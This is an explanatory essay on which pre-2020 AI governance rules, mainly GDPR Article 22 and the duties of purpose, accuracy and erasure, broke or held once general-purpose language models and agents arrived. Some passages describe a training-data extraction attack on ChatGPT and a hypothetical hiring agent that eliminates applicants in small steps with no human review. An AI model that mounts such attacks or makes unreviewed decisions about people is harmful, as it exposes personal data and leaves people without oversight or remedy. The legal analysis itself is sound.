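# Which pre-2020 AI governance rules broke when general-purpose language models arrived

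## What the older rules assumed and what general-purpose models changed

Between 2011 and 2019, governments, regulators and researchers wrote rules for automated systems, software that scores, sorts or makes decisions about people, or advises those who do. US bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk in 2011. The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and that year the US Congress amended medical device law to deal with software. Researchers proposed standard documents for datasets (datasheets, 2018) and models (model cards, 2019). In 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed on a definition of an AI system.

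The people who wrote these rules had no working general-purpose language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, to examine. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) argues that policymakers built their tools around systems trained for one defined job, and that the newer models lack many of the features those tools rely on. This claim is about the tools as a whole, and whether it is true of a particular rule depends on the rule's wording and on what happened when somebody tried to apply it.

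### The credit score, a system of the older kind

Credit scoring is a fair example of the systems the older rules were written for. Large US retailers and finance companies began using it in the late 1950s, and the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes how a scoring model is built. The builder starts with records of past borrowers, including many who defaulted (traditionally at least 1,500), and looks for the facts that best predict default. Credit records yield hundreds of candidates, of which a typical model keeps eight to fifteen. One might be the share of a borrower's credit limit already in use, divided into bands (below 50 percent, 50 to 90, and above 90). Each band carries a fixed number of points, and an applicant's score is the sum. A statistical method called logistic regression sets the points so that the sum tracks log(chance of repaying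 ÷ chance of defaulting), which the builder then rescales to a more convenient range, such as 300 to 850.

Before anyone uses the model, the builder tries it on borrowers whose records played no part in setting the points. The right answer for each of them is already on file, since they either repaid or did not, and so the lender knows how far to trust each band of scores. Fair Isaac, the firm behind the FICO score, reported that about 40 percent of new accounts went seriously bad among people scoring under 520, against less than 1 percent among those at 760 or above. The points then stay put until the builder re-estimates them, typically every couple of years. A supervisor who wants to know whether the model uses race or sex, which US law forbids, can read the list of inputs. (Whether some permitted input stands in for race is harder to settle, though the Federal Reserve could at least test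 a related point, and found that higher scores went with fewer defaults in every major demographic group.)

Even before general-purpose models, a credit-scoring model did not always have a single owner. Early on, lenders mostly built custom models from their own data, but from the end of the 1980s many bought a generic score instead. Fair Isaac designed the model, a credit-reporting agency ran it, and the lender chose the cut-off. Each party still had a settled role, and an applicant could easily find out who had refused the loan.

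### How a general-purpose language model differs

A general-purpose language model is trained on very broad text and can do many tasks its maker did not specify, following instructions from whoever uses it. It is a type of foundation model, a broadly trained model on which people build many different products. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers first pre-train such a model on billions or trillions of examples, which for a language model means training it to predict missing or upcoming words. They then refine it on narrower data and with feedback on its answers. Developers can do all this without training the model for a particular use, such as assessing loans, diagnosing patients or screening job applications.

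The prompt, the text a person types in, determines what a general-purpose language model is used for. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made this practical. Before GPT-3, getting good results on a new language task usually meant collecting thousands of labelled examples, or even hundreds of thousands, and retraining a model on them. Brown and colleagues instead described each task in the prompt, sometimes with a few dozen worked examples, and did not retrain the model. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 got 64.3 percent right from an instruction alone and 71.2 percent with examples, which matched or beat systems trained specifically for the test and working under the same conditions. The same model translated, unscrambled words and did three-digit arithmetic. It did poorly on some other tests, and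 nobody could have predicted which ones.

In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to its model through what it called a "text in, text out" interface (OpenAI, 2020). A customer's program sends text to OpenAI's servers and gets text back, without the customer ever holding a copy of the model. OpenAI said it chose this arrangement partly because downstream uses were hard to predict, and it could cut off a customer whose use turned out to be harmful. It also reviewed each proposed application before launch, asking what the application was for and who would use it. In effect, the company was trying to get a stated purpose for each application because the model itself didn't have one.

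More firms soon stood between maker and user. Later in 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. It helps here to separate a model from a system: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that wraps several models in a chat window, filters and web access. A provider is the organisation that develops a model or system and supplies it to others; a deployer puts a system to use in its own work. The EU's AI Act, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets it out, splits the first role in two, so that one company may provide the model, another may build a customer service system on it, and a third, the deployer, may run that system for its customers. (Usage varies. Some legal scholars call the firm in the middle the deployer.)

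Providers also keep changing the models they serve. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 10 January 2026 the company shortened the time one ChatGPT model spent reasoning at two of its settings and accidentally shortened it at another, which it corrected on 4 February. On 11 March it withdrew an older family of models from ChatGPT and automatically moved existing conversations to the successors. Such changes are routine for online software, but a credit score on a two-year cycle did not change this way. If anyone can download a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), however, a deployer can keep its own copy unchanged.

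Developers have recently built language models into agents, systems in which a model plans and takes actions through software tools over several steps instead of only answering. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agents. Some browser agents, which click and type on websites, gave users no easy way to step in before the task ended. Almost all of the 30 relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

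### Five assumptions

The older rules lean, in different mixtures, on five assumptions that were roughly true of a credit score.

*Fixed purpose* is the assumption that a system's use is known and settled before anyone assesses it. A credit-scoring system ranks borrowers, but the same language model may draft both contracts and children's stories. Wang and colleagues point out that contracts raise concerns about invented citations and client confidentiality, while stories raise concerns about suitability for children. These uses mostly share technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are a weak guide to harm.

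The older rules assumed an *identifiable decision*, meaning that one could point to the output, the moment and the person affected. For example, a lender refuses a named applicant on a given day because the score fell below the cut-off. If a language model instead summarises the application for a loan officer, there is still a decision, but the model's influence on it lies somewhere in the wording of the summary. Agents pose a different problem. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish the goal, which the user sets, from the means, which the agent works out for itself, and a single goal may lead to dozens of actions that no person chose individually.

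*Single deployer* is the assumption that one organisation controls the system and can answer for all of it. Reed and colleagues, whose work Microsoft funded, argue that nobody in the chain now sees the whole system, because the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not its uses, while the firm deploying it knows the uses but not the weaknesses. Staufer and colleagues found the same problem in business software that lets customers assemble their own agents, where the platform cannot foresee every setting and the customer cannot inspect the model. Wang and colleagues argue that someone is still responsible, because the few firms at the top of the chain keep control of what they release and have great market power.

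The *stable version* assumption is that the system someone assessed is the system that stays in use. There is now considerable evidence against it. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent between March and June 2023. Formatting alone can stop code from running as delivered, so the drop need not mean the model got worse at programming, but it was still a problem for businesses whose software expected working code. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5, run twice under one model name two months apart, in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 access points from ten providers over more than four months, and concludes that undisclosed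 changes are pervasive. Its method infers changes from statistical shifts in the output, so it can't show whether they mattered to anyone.

A careful deployer can regain some stability by fixing on a dated version of a model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that five of the nine providers it examined document a way to do this. The default is often less stable. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, has been in service since May 2024, while the model behind it has gone through several versions.

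The last assumption is *checkable output*, meaning that one can compare what the system produces with a known right answer. According to Wang and colleagues, this gave older evaluators an obvious target, a range of inputs they could define in advance, and tests that others could repeat. A request to "write a kind letter to this customer" offers none of these. The assumption still holds for many language model tasks, such as arithmetic and computer-verified proofs, but success on these tasks can make models look more capable than they are. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

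These assumptions are connected, and the lack of a fixed purpose seems to cause most of the problems, because without a stated task there is nothing definite to test against and it is unclear who could have foreseen the harm. A firm could restore a fixed purpose. A lender, for example, could fix a language model's version and allow it only two outputs, accept and refuse. Much of what the older rules assumed would then hold again. Wang and colleagues would still count the model as general-purpose, since the company that made it knew nothing about lending decisions and the lender knows little about how the company made it. I think these restrictions would make it easy again to meet a duty to test the system, but the lender would still find it hard to meet a duty to explain it.

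### What counts as breaking

A law, as *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025) reminds its readers, covers certain activities and binds certain people, and anyone reading one should settle both points before going further. Two more questions follow once it does apply, which makes four to put to every rule:

1. Does it still apply to general-purpose language models?
2. Does it name someone who can comply?
3. Can that person perform the duty?
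4. Does performing it reduce the harm the rule was written for?

A rule broke if it no longer covers general-purpose models, places duties on someone who cannot comply, or requires something impossible. A rule without these problems can still fail if firms comply but the harm continues. That failure is harder to prove because it takes evidence about harms as well as the rule's text.

A rule stays in force until the body that made it repeals or replaces it, even if a new technology makes it impossible to follow or defeats its purpose. A New Mexico bill that Wang and colleagues discuss would require disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an AI system's outputs. For a credit score, that is a list of eight to fifteen items. The bill would also apply to a language model and identify a company that must comply, but the company would have no such list to hand over. A duty to publish safety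 tests could be met without telling readers about the model in use. Seven of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined already publish measured results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model on its servers is the one it tested. All seven could comply in full while publishing results for a model they no longer use.

What became of a rule is a separate matter from what went wrong with it, and there are five verdicts:

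- *held*: the rule covers the models on its ordinary reading, and still works;
- *held by reinterpretation*: the text stayed the same, and a court or regulator read it in a new way;
- *rewritten*: the responsible body changed the text;
- *excluded the models*: the responsible body declared that the rule does not cover them;
- *never reached them*: the text did not cover them to begin with, and nobody has changed that.

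A long law can earn different verdicts for different articles.

The cases are rules written for automated systems, or adapted to them, between 2011 and 2019 that have since been the subject of a ruling, investigation, revision or official guidance involving language models. They range from binding law to a documentation practice among researchers. This selection leaves out rules that nobody tried to apply to language models, so the tally of verdicts cannot show what share of all older rules broke. General theories of why law lags behind technology have to wait until the cases have been compared.

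The period covered ends in 2019 because GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. Its predecessor, GPT-2, was already available in 2019, and a very attentive official might have foreseen the change from it. But Brown and colleagues later judged GPT-2's results from prompts alone far inferior to those of specially trained systems, and it answered only 4 percent of one set of factual questions correctly. In 2019, the assumption that every system has one job still fit nearly everything on the market. The one later case is the EU AI Act, which the European Commission drafted in 2021 on the same assumptions and whose subsequent revision is the best documented.

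## GDPR Article 22: decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people that a machine makes without human help. The EU's 1995 data protection directive contained a similar rule, and lawyers disagreed about its wording long before language models arrived. Some of the problems with applying Article 22 to these models therefore date back to the earlier rule.

Article 22 applies only when three conditions are met: there must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them "similarly significantly". Automated processing includes profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate someone or predict their behaviour. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without human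 intervention.

A controller (whoever decides why and how to process personal data) may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When relying on contract or consent, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or trade union membership, need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Other articles require the controller to tell people that it makes automated decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

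### How much human involvement is enough

The EU's data protection authorities, who then met as the Article 29 Working Party, issued guidelines on the article in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. Under these guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's results without any real influence on them. Otherwise, a company could escape the article by having someone click "approve" on whatever the software proposed. For a review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

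Courts have applied much the same test. Uber had not shown that its staff had more than a symbolic role in deactivating several drivers' accounts, so the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in April 2023 that the decisions were automated.

The test depends on what a person actually did, which outsiders can rarely see. A bank employee who overturns one automated refusal in a hundred may have considered them all carefully or accepted the other ninety-nine without review.

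### SCHUFA and the score that became a decision

The leading judgment on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. It comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

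OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that a credit agency makes a decision under Article 22 when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". SCHUFA had argued that its score was only a preparatory act and that the bank made the decision. This is a natural way to use the word "decision", and it would have kept credit agencies outside Article 22, but the court found that all three conditions were met. It thought the concept of a decision broad enough to include calculating how likely someone is to repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. For the effect on the applicant, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a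 low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The court's other reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank had made a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA. She could have asked the bank, but a bank generally does not know how the agency arrived at the score. Two firms could then have avoided Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

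Under the judgment, once the score counts as the decision, whether that decision is "solely" automated depends on how SCHUFA calculates scores. A bank clerk who opens the file afterwards matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on them. The court did not say how strong that reliance must be. It took the wording from the question the Wiesbaden court had put to it, along with the finding about refusals. A score clearly qualifies if it settles almost every case, but might not if it settles only seven in ten.

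The CJEU also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the three exceptions even to produce its scores. A German provision on scoring might have supplied one, but the Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts about it because it regulated the use of scores and not their production.

### What the controller has to explain

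In February 2025 the same court ruled on what the explanation must contain, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow them. The court suggested that a controller might instead show how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

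A points-based credit score suits this kind of explanation well. A lender can tell an applicant that she lost points because she was using 60 percent of her credit limit, and that she would have passed if she had been using less than 50 percent.

Regulators enforce these duties in such cases. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000. The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit records, and the company failed to explain the refusals properly when the customers asked.

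### A recruiter, a chatbot and 200 CVs

Suppose a recruiter asks a general chatbot to rank 200 applicants for one post by their CVs, then interviews the top ten. The chatbot produces the ranking, and the recruiter chooses to invite ten people. The other 190 are rejected. The effect on them is probably significant enough for Article 22, since the 2018 guidelines include decisions that deny someone an employment opportunity.

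Whether the rejections were solely automated depends on what the recruiter did with the 190. A recruiter who read every CV and used the ranking as a second opinion made the decision personally. One who read only the top ten exercised judgment about those applicants but not about the rest, so the applicant in 147th place lost the chance of an interview because of the chatbot's output alone. The test therefore has to be applied to each applicant separately.

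SCHUFA provides another way to reach the same result. Because the recruiter drew strongly on the ranking, the ranking itself may count as the decision, but it is unclear whose decision it would then be.

The chatbot's provider is harder to treat as the decision-maker than SCHUFA was. SCHUFA had decided what to predict, collected the data and designed a score for lenders to use. The chatbot's provider did none of this and did not know that anyone was hiring. The recruiter supplied the CVs and chose the criterion, which may have been no more than "best fit for the job". There is still a case for treating the provider as the decision-maker, because its model turned the CVs into a ranking and the employer cannot see how. The applicant is left in a position close to the one that worried the court, since one organisation has the duty to explain the decision while the other knows more about how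 the model works.

The CJEU's ruling in SCHUFA also concerned one controller passing a score to another. A provider selling a chatbot to businesses normally handles their data on their instructions, so it is a processor under the GDPR, and Article 22 requires controllers to provide the safeguards. If the provider keeps the conversations to train its models, it becomes a controller for the training, but not for choosing whom to interview. So SCHUFA probably does not make the provider a decision-maker. A firm that builds a CV-ranking product on someone else's model, with its own criteria and scores, looks much more like a credit agency.

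That leaves the employer to explain the ranking. It can hand over the prompt, but that shows only what the recruiter asked for. It can ask the chatbot why it ranked someone 147th, but the model writes its answer afterwards, and even a plausible answer may not describe how the ranking was produced. A better method, which follows the court's own suggestion, would be to change one fact in the CV, run the ranking twenty times with the change and twenty times without it, and report how often the applicant reached the top ten in each case. The repetition is necessary because a chatbot can rank the same CVs differently each time. This would be a decent and inexpensive explanation, but the employer must have kept the prompt and the CVs in their original order, and must have used a fixed, dated version of the model, if the provider offers one.

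The employer also needs an exception. Consent is doubtful because someone who wants a job is hardly free to refuse. The 2018 guidelines accept that automated sifting may be necessary for entering into a contract when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications, because nobody could practically read them all. That reasoning is hard to apply to two hundred CVs, which a person could read in a few days.

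The problem is worse with sensitive data, since a CV may mention a union post, a church or a long illness. Because a language model processes the whole text rather than a short list of inputs that can be checked, the employer would struggle to show that the illness did not affect the decision.

### An agent that rejects people in small steps

Suppose the employer instead gives an agent access to the application inbox, the calendar and the applicant database, and tells it to fill the post. Over two weeks, the agent asks some applicants for a missing certificate and moves them down the queue if they take more than two days to reply. It offers interview slots from the top of the queue and closes the vacancy when the slots are full. One applicant who replied on the third day hears nothing more.

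No single step here looks like a rejection. Asking for a certificate has no significant effect on anyone, and offering a slot to one person is not obviously a decision about another. The CJEU said that "decision" covers many sorts of act, but it was not considering a series of small acts that add up to a refusal. Its concern about circumvention is more helpful, because if two firms cannot avoid Article 22 by splitting a refusal between them, it would be odd if one firm could do so by splitting it into forty steps. A court could fairly treat the whole sequence as one decision. Since nobody intervened at any point, it would be easier to show that this decision was based "solely" on automated processing than it was with the chatbot.

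The applicant's rights would still be hard to use. Human intervention does little once the vacancy has closed. The employer's records may list every step the agent took without showing which ones affected the outcome. Having a manager approve the interview list would not help much either, because the manager would see only the people on it, not the applicant eliminated on the third day.

### Why the employer is still bound

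The employer, however, remains responsible in both examples. It chose the tool, set the purpose and held the CVs, so it is the controller whatever the provider's position. An employer that cannot explain its chatbot's ranking can still comply with the law by having a person read the applications, since it was never obliged to automate. On this view, nobody should rely solely on an unexplainable model for such decisions, and Article 22 is working as intended when it forbids the practice.

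This seems right as a reading of the law. The article still applies, and the party it binds can comply. It is less certain that the article reduces the harm, because someone first has to find out how the decision was made. The Hamburg customers knew that a company had refused them despite good credit, and asked why. An applicant whom a recruiter rejected with the help of a chatbot gets the same email as every other rejected applicant. The employer may not know about the chatbot either, if the recruiter used a personal account.

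### Old faults and new ones

Much of this difficulty predates language models. Since 1995, the word "solely" had let organisations avoid the rule by adding token human review. Canada's 2019 directive avoided this problem by also covering systems that assist an official. The dispute over explanations is as old as the GDPR, whose preamble mentions a right to have a decision explained, while Article 22 does not. SCHUFA arose from a 2018 complaint about a credit score calculated with ordinary statistics, so the division of labour between firms and the accompanying trade secrecy were already causing problems.

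General-purpose models added a problem that the SCHUFA ruling cannot easily solve. The CJEU closed the gap in that case by placing the duty on the firm that had designed the score for lenders. In the CV example, no upstream firm designed a ranking. Automated screening has also become much easier to do. In 2016, an employer generally had to buy a system for it, which left a contract and someone to question, whereas a recruiter can now do the same screening in a web browser.

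Suppose instead that the recruiter asks the model for a half-page summary of each of the 200 CVs, reads them all and picks ten people. The recruiter has the authority to decide and has plainly thought about the choice, but a summary may have left out a project that would have won someone an interview. The 2018 guidelines say the reviewer should consider all the relevant data, and here the recruiter saw only the data the model included. It is also much harder to measure how strongly a recruiter draws on a summary than how often a bank follows a score.

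The EU's Article 22 has *held by reinterpretation*, because the CJEU widened its reach without any change to the text. The court did so in the context of credit scores, so extending its reading to chatbots is an inference. The duty to explain is the article's weakest part when a language model is involved.

### Rewriting the article

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These allow most significant decisions to be made by machine alone, as long as the organisation provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rule still applies to decisions that rely on sensitive data.

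The UK Parliament also defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

This turns the central idea of the 2018 guidelines into statute, and the 190 rejections would probably still count as solely automated under it. But a British employer no longer needs contract, consent or a special law to justify them. It has to offer the safeguards and keep sensitive data out of the decision. Keeping sensitive data out may be the harder requirement when a model reads whole CVs.

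On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would have recast the article from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of cases in which organisations may make them. Those cases were still necessity for a contract, authorisation by law and consent, but a decision could now count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". According to the accompanying recital, a controller choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

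This would matter a great deal to the recruiter with 200 CVs. At present, the obvious objection to the contract exception is that a person could have read the CVs. That objection would fail under the Commission's wording. The employer would still have to show that the decision was necessary, but the recital compares automated methods only with each other.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, first rejected the change and later took up part of it. Its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft of 20 February, deleted the new Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft*, arguing that the Commission's version could have made automated decisions easier to justify in contractual settings, and urged governments not to reopen the matter. Governments reopened it anyway, and the Council's *Mandate for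 negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, appears to restore the original "right not to be subject" while keeping the Commission's words about contracts, which would give employers the wider exception.

The changes in the Commission and Council drafts address an old argument about what "necessary" means. The drafts do not define "decision" or "solely", and they give the supplier of a general-purpose model no duty under Article 22.

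Member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the position on personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. The June draft shows which way the Council was leaning, but governments negotiated for four more months, so the agreed wording may differ.

In late October, the European Parliament had still not adopted a position (Rijo 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described Parliament's camps as far apart earlier that month. EU leaders had asked in March for a deal by the end of 2026, but negotiations with the Council can begin only once Parliament has a position.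 Until the two agree, the 2016 wording of Article 22 stays in force.

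## GDPR limits on purpose, accuracy and erasure

Article 22 applies only once a machine makes a decision about someone. Most of the GDPR applies earlier, as soon as an organisation collects or stores personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Four of its duties matter most for language models. A controller must collect data for a "specified, explicit and legitimate" purpose and may not reuse the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. It needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6, which include consent, a contract with the person and the controller's own "legitimate interests". It must take every reasonable step to correct or delete inaccurate data. A person can also demand correction or, in certain circumstances, erasure, and the controller normally has a month to respond.

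A gym can meet all four duties easily. It collects a member's address and bank details to run the membership, with the contract as its lawful basis. If the address is wrong, staff look up the member's record and correct it. When the member leaves, the gym deletes the record, except for invoices that tax law requires it to keep. This works because the gym knew why it wanted the data, each entry is either right or wrong, and staff can find it.

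A language model has no separate record for each person that someone could look up. Training adjusts billions of weights by small amounts, and what the model learns about one person is spread across weights it also uses for French grammar and chess openings. It can also state things about people that appear nowhere in its training data. If asked for the birthday of someone the data hardly mention, it may produce a plausible date, and there is then no faulty record to correct.

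### Stating a purpose for a general-purpose model

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses in advance, so a strict reading of purpose limitation would forbid training it. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, offered a more workable reading in guidance first published in April 2024. Developers who know the use must state it, while those who don't may name the type of system and the functions it can technically perform. The CNIL considers "developing a generative AI" too vague a purpose, but it accepts developing a large language model that can answer questions, draft emails and reports, translate, and summarise text. It also encourages developers to name the riskiest foreseeable capabilities and any functions they have ruled out by design.

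This is a list of abilities, which is less definite than a gym's purpose. "Translating text" could mean translating for tourists or for border police. The statement still has some effect, because a company that has announced a text model cannot quietly use the same data to build face recognition, and a firm that later builds a product on the model must state its own purpose for the data it handles. But the people whose data trained the model will probably never hear of that product.

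Reusing old data is harder to justify. A social network that wants to train a model on holiday photographs posted in 2009 must show that training is compatible with the original purpose of sharing them with friends. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, left this question out of its main opinion on AI models. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), issued for consultation in July, confirm that purpose limitation applies to scraping and suggest that developers set precise criteria for what they collect. The duty has *held by reinterpretation*, mainly through the CNIL's reading of it.

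### A lawful basis for training

A company that scrapes the web has no contract with the people whose data it collects and no practical way to ask for their consent. That leaves legitimate interest as its legal basis, and the EDPB notes that private developers often rely on it. The company must have a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. A developer is more likely to meet the last condition if, for example, it skips sites that clearly oppose scraping, filters out some kinds of data, or replaces names with artificial ones.

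The Board accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest could in principle support training. In May 2025 a court in Cologne took the same view of Meta's plan to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop it. The court's view was provisional because it was deciding in summary proceedings.

People may object when a company processes their data on this basis, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The right is most useful before training starts. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls it largely theoretical afterwards, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a finished model. It also notes that people generally do not expect companies to train models on their data, which counts against the developer in the balancing test.

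For ordinary personal data this duty has *held*, because regulators applied an existing legal basis and an existing test to a new activity. But to use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, a controller needs one of a separate list of exceptions, which does not include legitimate interest. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. It would cover a patient's own public blog but not a neighbour's post about the patient's illness, and a large crawl of the web will contain both. Read strictly, the GDPR therefore requires an exception for all the sensitive data in an open crawl, which no developer can ensure, however carefully it filters.

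### Whether a model contains personal data

The right to erasure raises a prior question. If a finished model contains no personal data, there is nothing in it to erase.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that a language model does not contain personal data. Before training, software splits text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and the model's weights then capture how tokens relate to one another. No single token or weight identifies anyone. The commissioner contrasted them with identifiers that the CJEU had treated as personal data, such as an internet address, which can lead an investigator to a particular user. A model may output a true fact about someone, but on this view it generates the sentence anew, so only the output contains personal data. The commissioner also doubted that methods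 of extracting training text would change this conclusion, given the effort they might take.

The EDPB disagreed five months later in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish authority had requested. It reasoned that a model can retain information about people in mathematical form, and that the form does not matter if somebody can get the information out again. Anonymity therefore depends on the individual model. The developer has to show that the likelihood of anyone extracting training data about people from the model and the likelihood of ordinary questions bringing up such data, even by accident, are both "insignificant", taking into account every means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A regulator checking the claim would look at how the developer chose and filtered its sources and trained the model, and how well the model withstood known attacks.

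Hamburg looked at what a model's file contains, while the Board looked at what someone can extract from it. The Board's approach seems better, because an encrypted customer list looks like noise but still holds personal data for anyone with the key. The comparison is imperfect because decryption recovers the whole list exactly, whereas a model reproduces some training passages word for word, garbles others and has lost most of them.

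*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a single word forever, eventually began to print training text, some of it with people's contact details. About $200 of queries was enough to produce more than 10,000 passages. Users can also get a famous politician's birthplace from any general-purpose model simply by asking. The Board did not say that such models fail its test, but it is hard to see how one could pass.

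The two views lead to different rights. In the Hamburg commissioner's view, a person can ask a company to erase data from its training files, or to deal with what its chatbot says, but has no claim on the model itself. The commissioner also said that a firm may lawfully use a model even if its developer broke the law in training it. Under the Board's opinion, keeping a model that is not anonymous counts as processing personal data, so the rights to correction and erasure extend to it. A firm that deploys someone else's model should check, to an appropriate degree, whether the developer trained it lawfully. In a serious case, a regulator could order the developer to delete the training data or the model.

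The Board did not explain how a developer should remove one person's data from a model and keep the rest. Retraining without that data is the only sure way, but it is far too expensive to do for a single request. "Unlearning" techniques exist, but they can leave traces of the data or damage the model's other abilities. In February 2025 the CNIL accepted that, if retraining would be disproportionate, a developer may instead filter the model's output so that the information does not appear.

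For a chatbot on the provider's own servers, the two positions then have much the same result, because each gives the person a filter. The results differ when anyone can download the weights, because the provider cannot install a filter on copies it no longer controls. Under Hamburg's position, merely storing such a copy is not processing, whereas under the Board's test thousands of firms and hobbyists might be holding personal data about people they have never heard of.

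The right to erasure has *held by reinterpretation*, but the new reading gives people less than the old one. When a former member asks a gym to erase their address, the gym deletes it, whereas an AI company that gets a similar request may only block its model from giving out the information, which remains in the model's weights.

### Italy's case against ChatGPT

The longest test of these duties began with a data breach on 20 March 2023, when a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew the service there. Besides the breach, the Garante objected that OpenAI had no apparent lawful basis for the training, gave the public too little information and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT's statements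 about people were not always accurate.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had met a list of conditions. One was to let people have false statements about them corrected, with erasure allowed as an alternative. OpenAI told the Garante that correction was technically impossible for the time being and offered a way to request erasure instead. The Garante had therefore accepted erasure in place of the correction the law provides for, within a month of ordering OpenAI to stop.

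Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) lists later investigations by authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states, and the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate them. In May 2024 the task force gave its preliminary view that a warning that answers may be wrong was useful but not enough to satisfy the duty of accuracy. It also would not accept technical impossibility as an excuse.

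In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed an accuracy complaint with the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person as well. A second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. He had never been accused of any crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

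OpenAI had meanwhile added web search to ChatGPT, and by the time of the complaint it no longer produced the false story about Holmen. For people with some presence online, web search is probably the best remedy so far, since the model can draw on a page that someone can correct. Searching doesn't change the model's weights, however, and noyb argued that they might still contain the false information.

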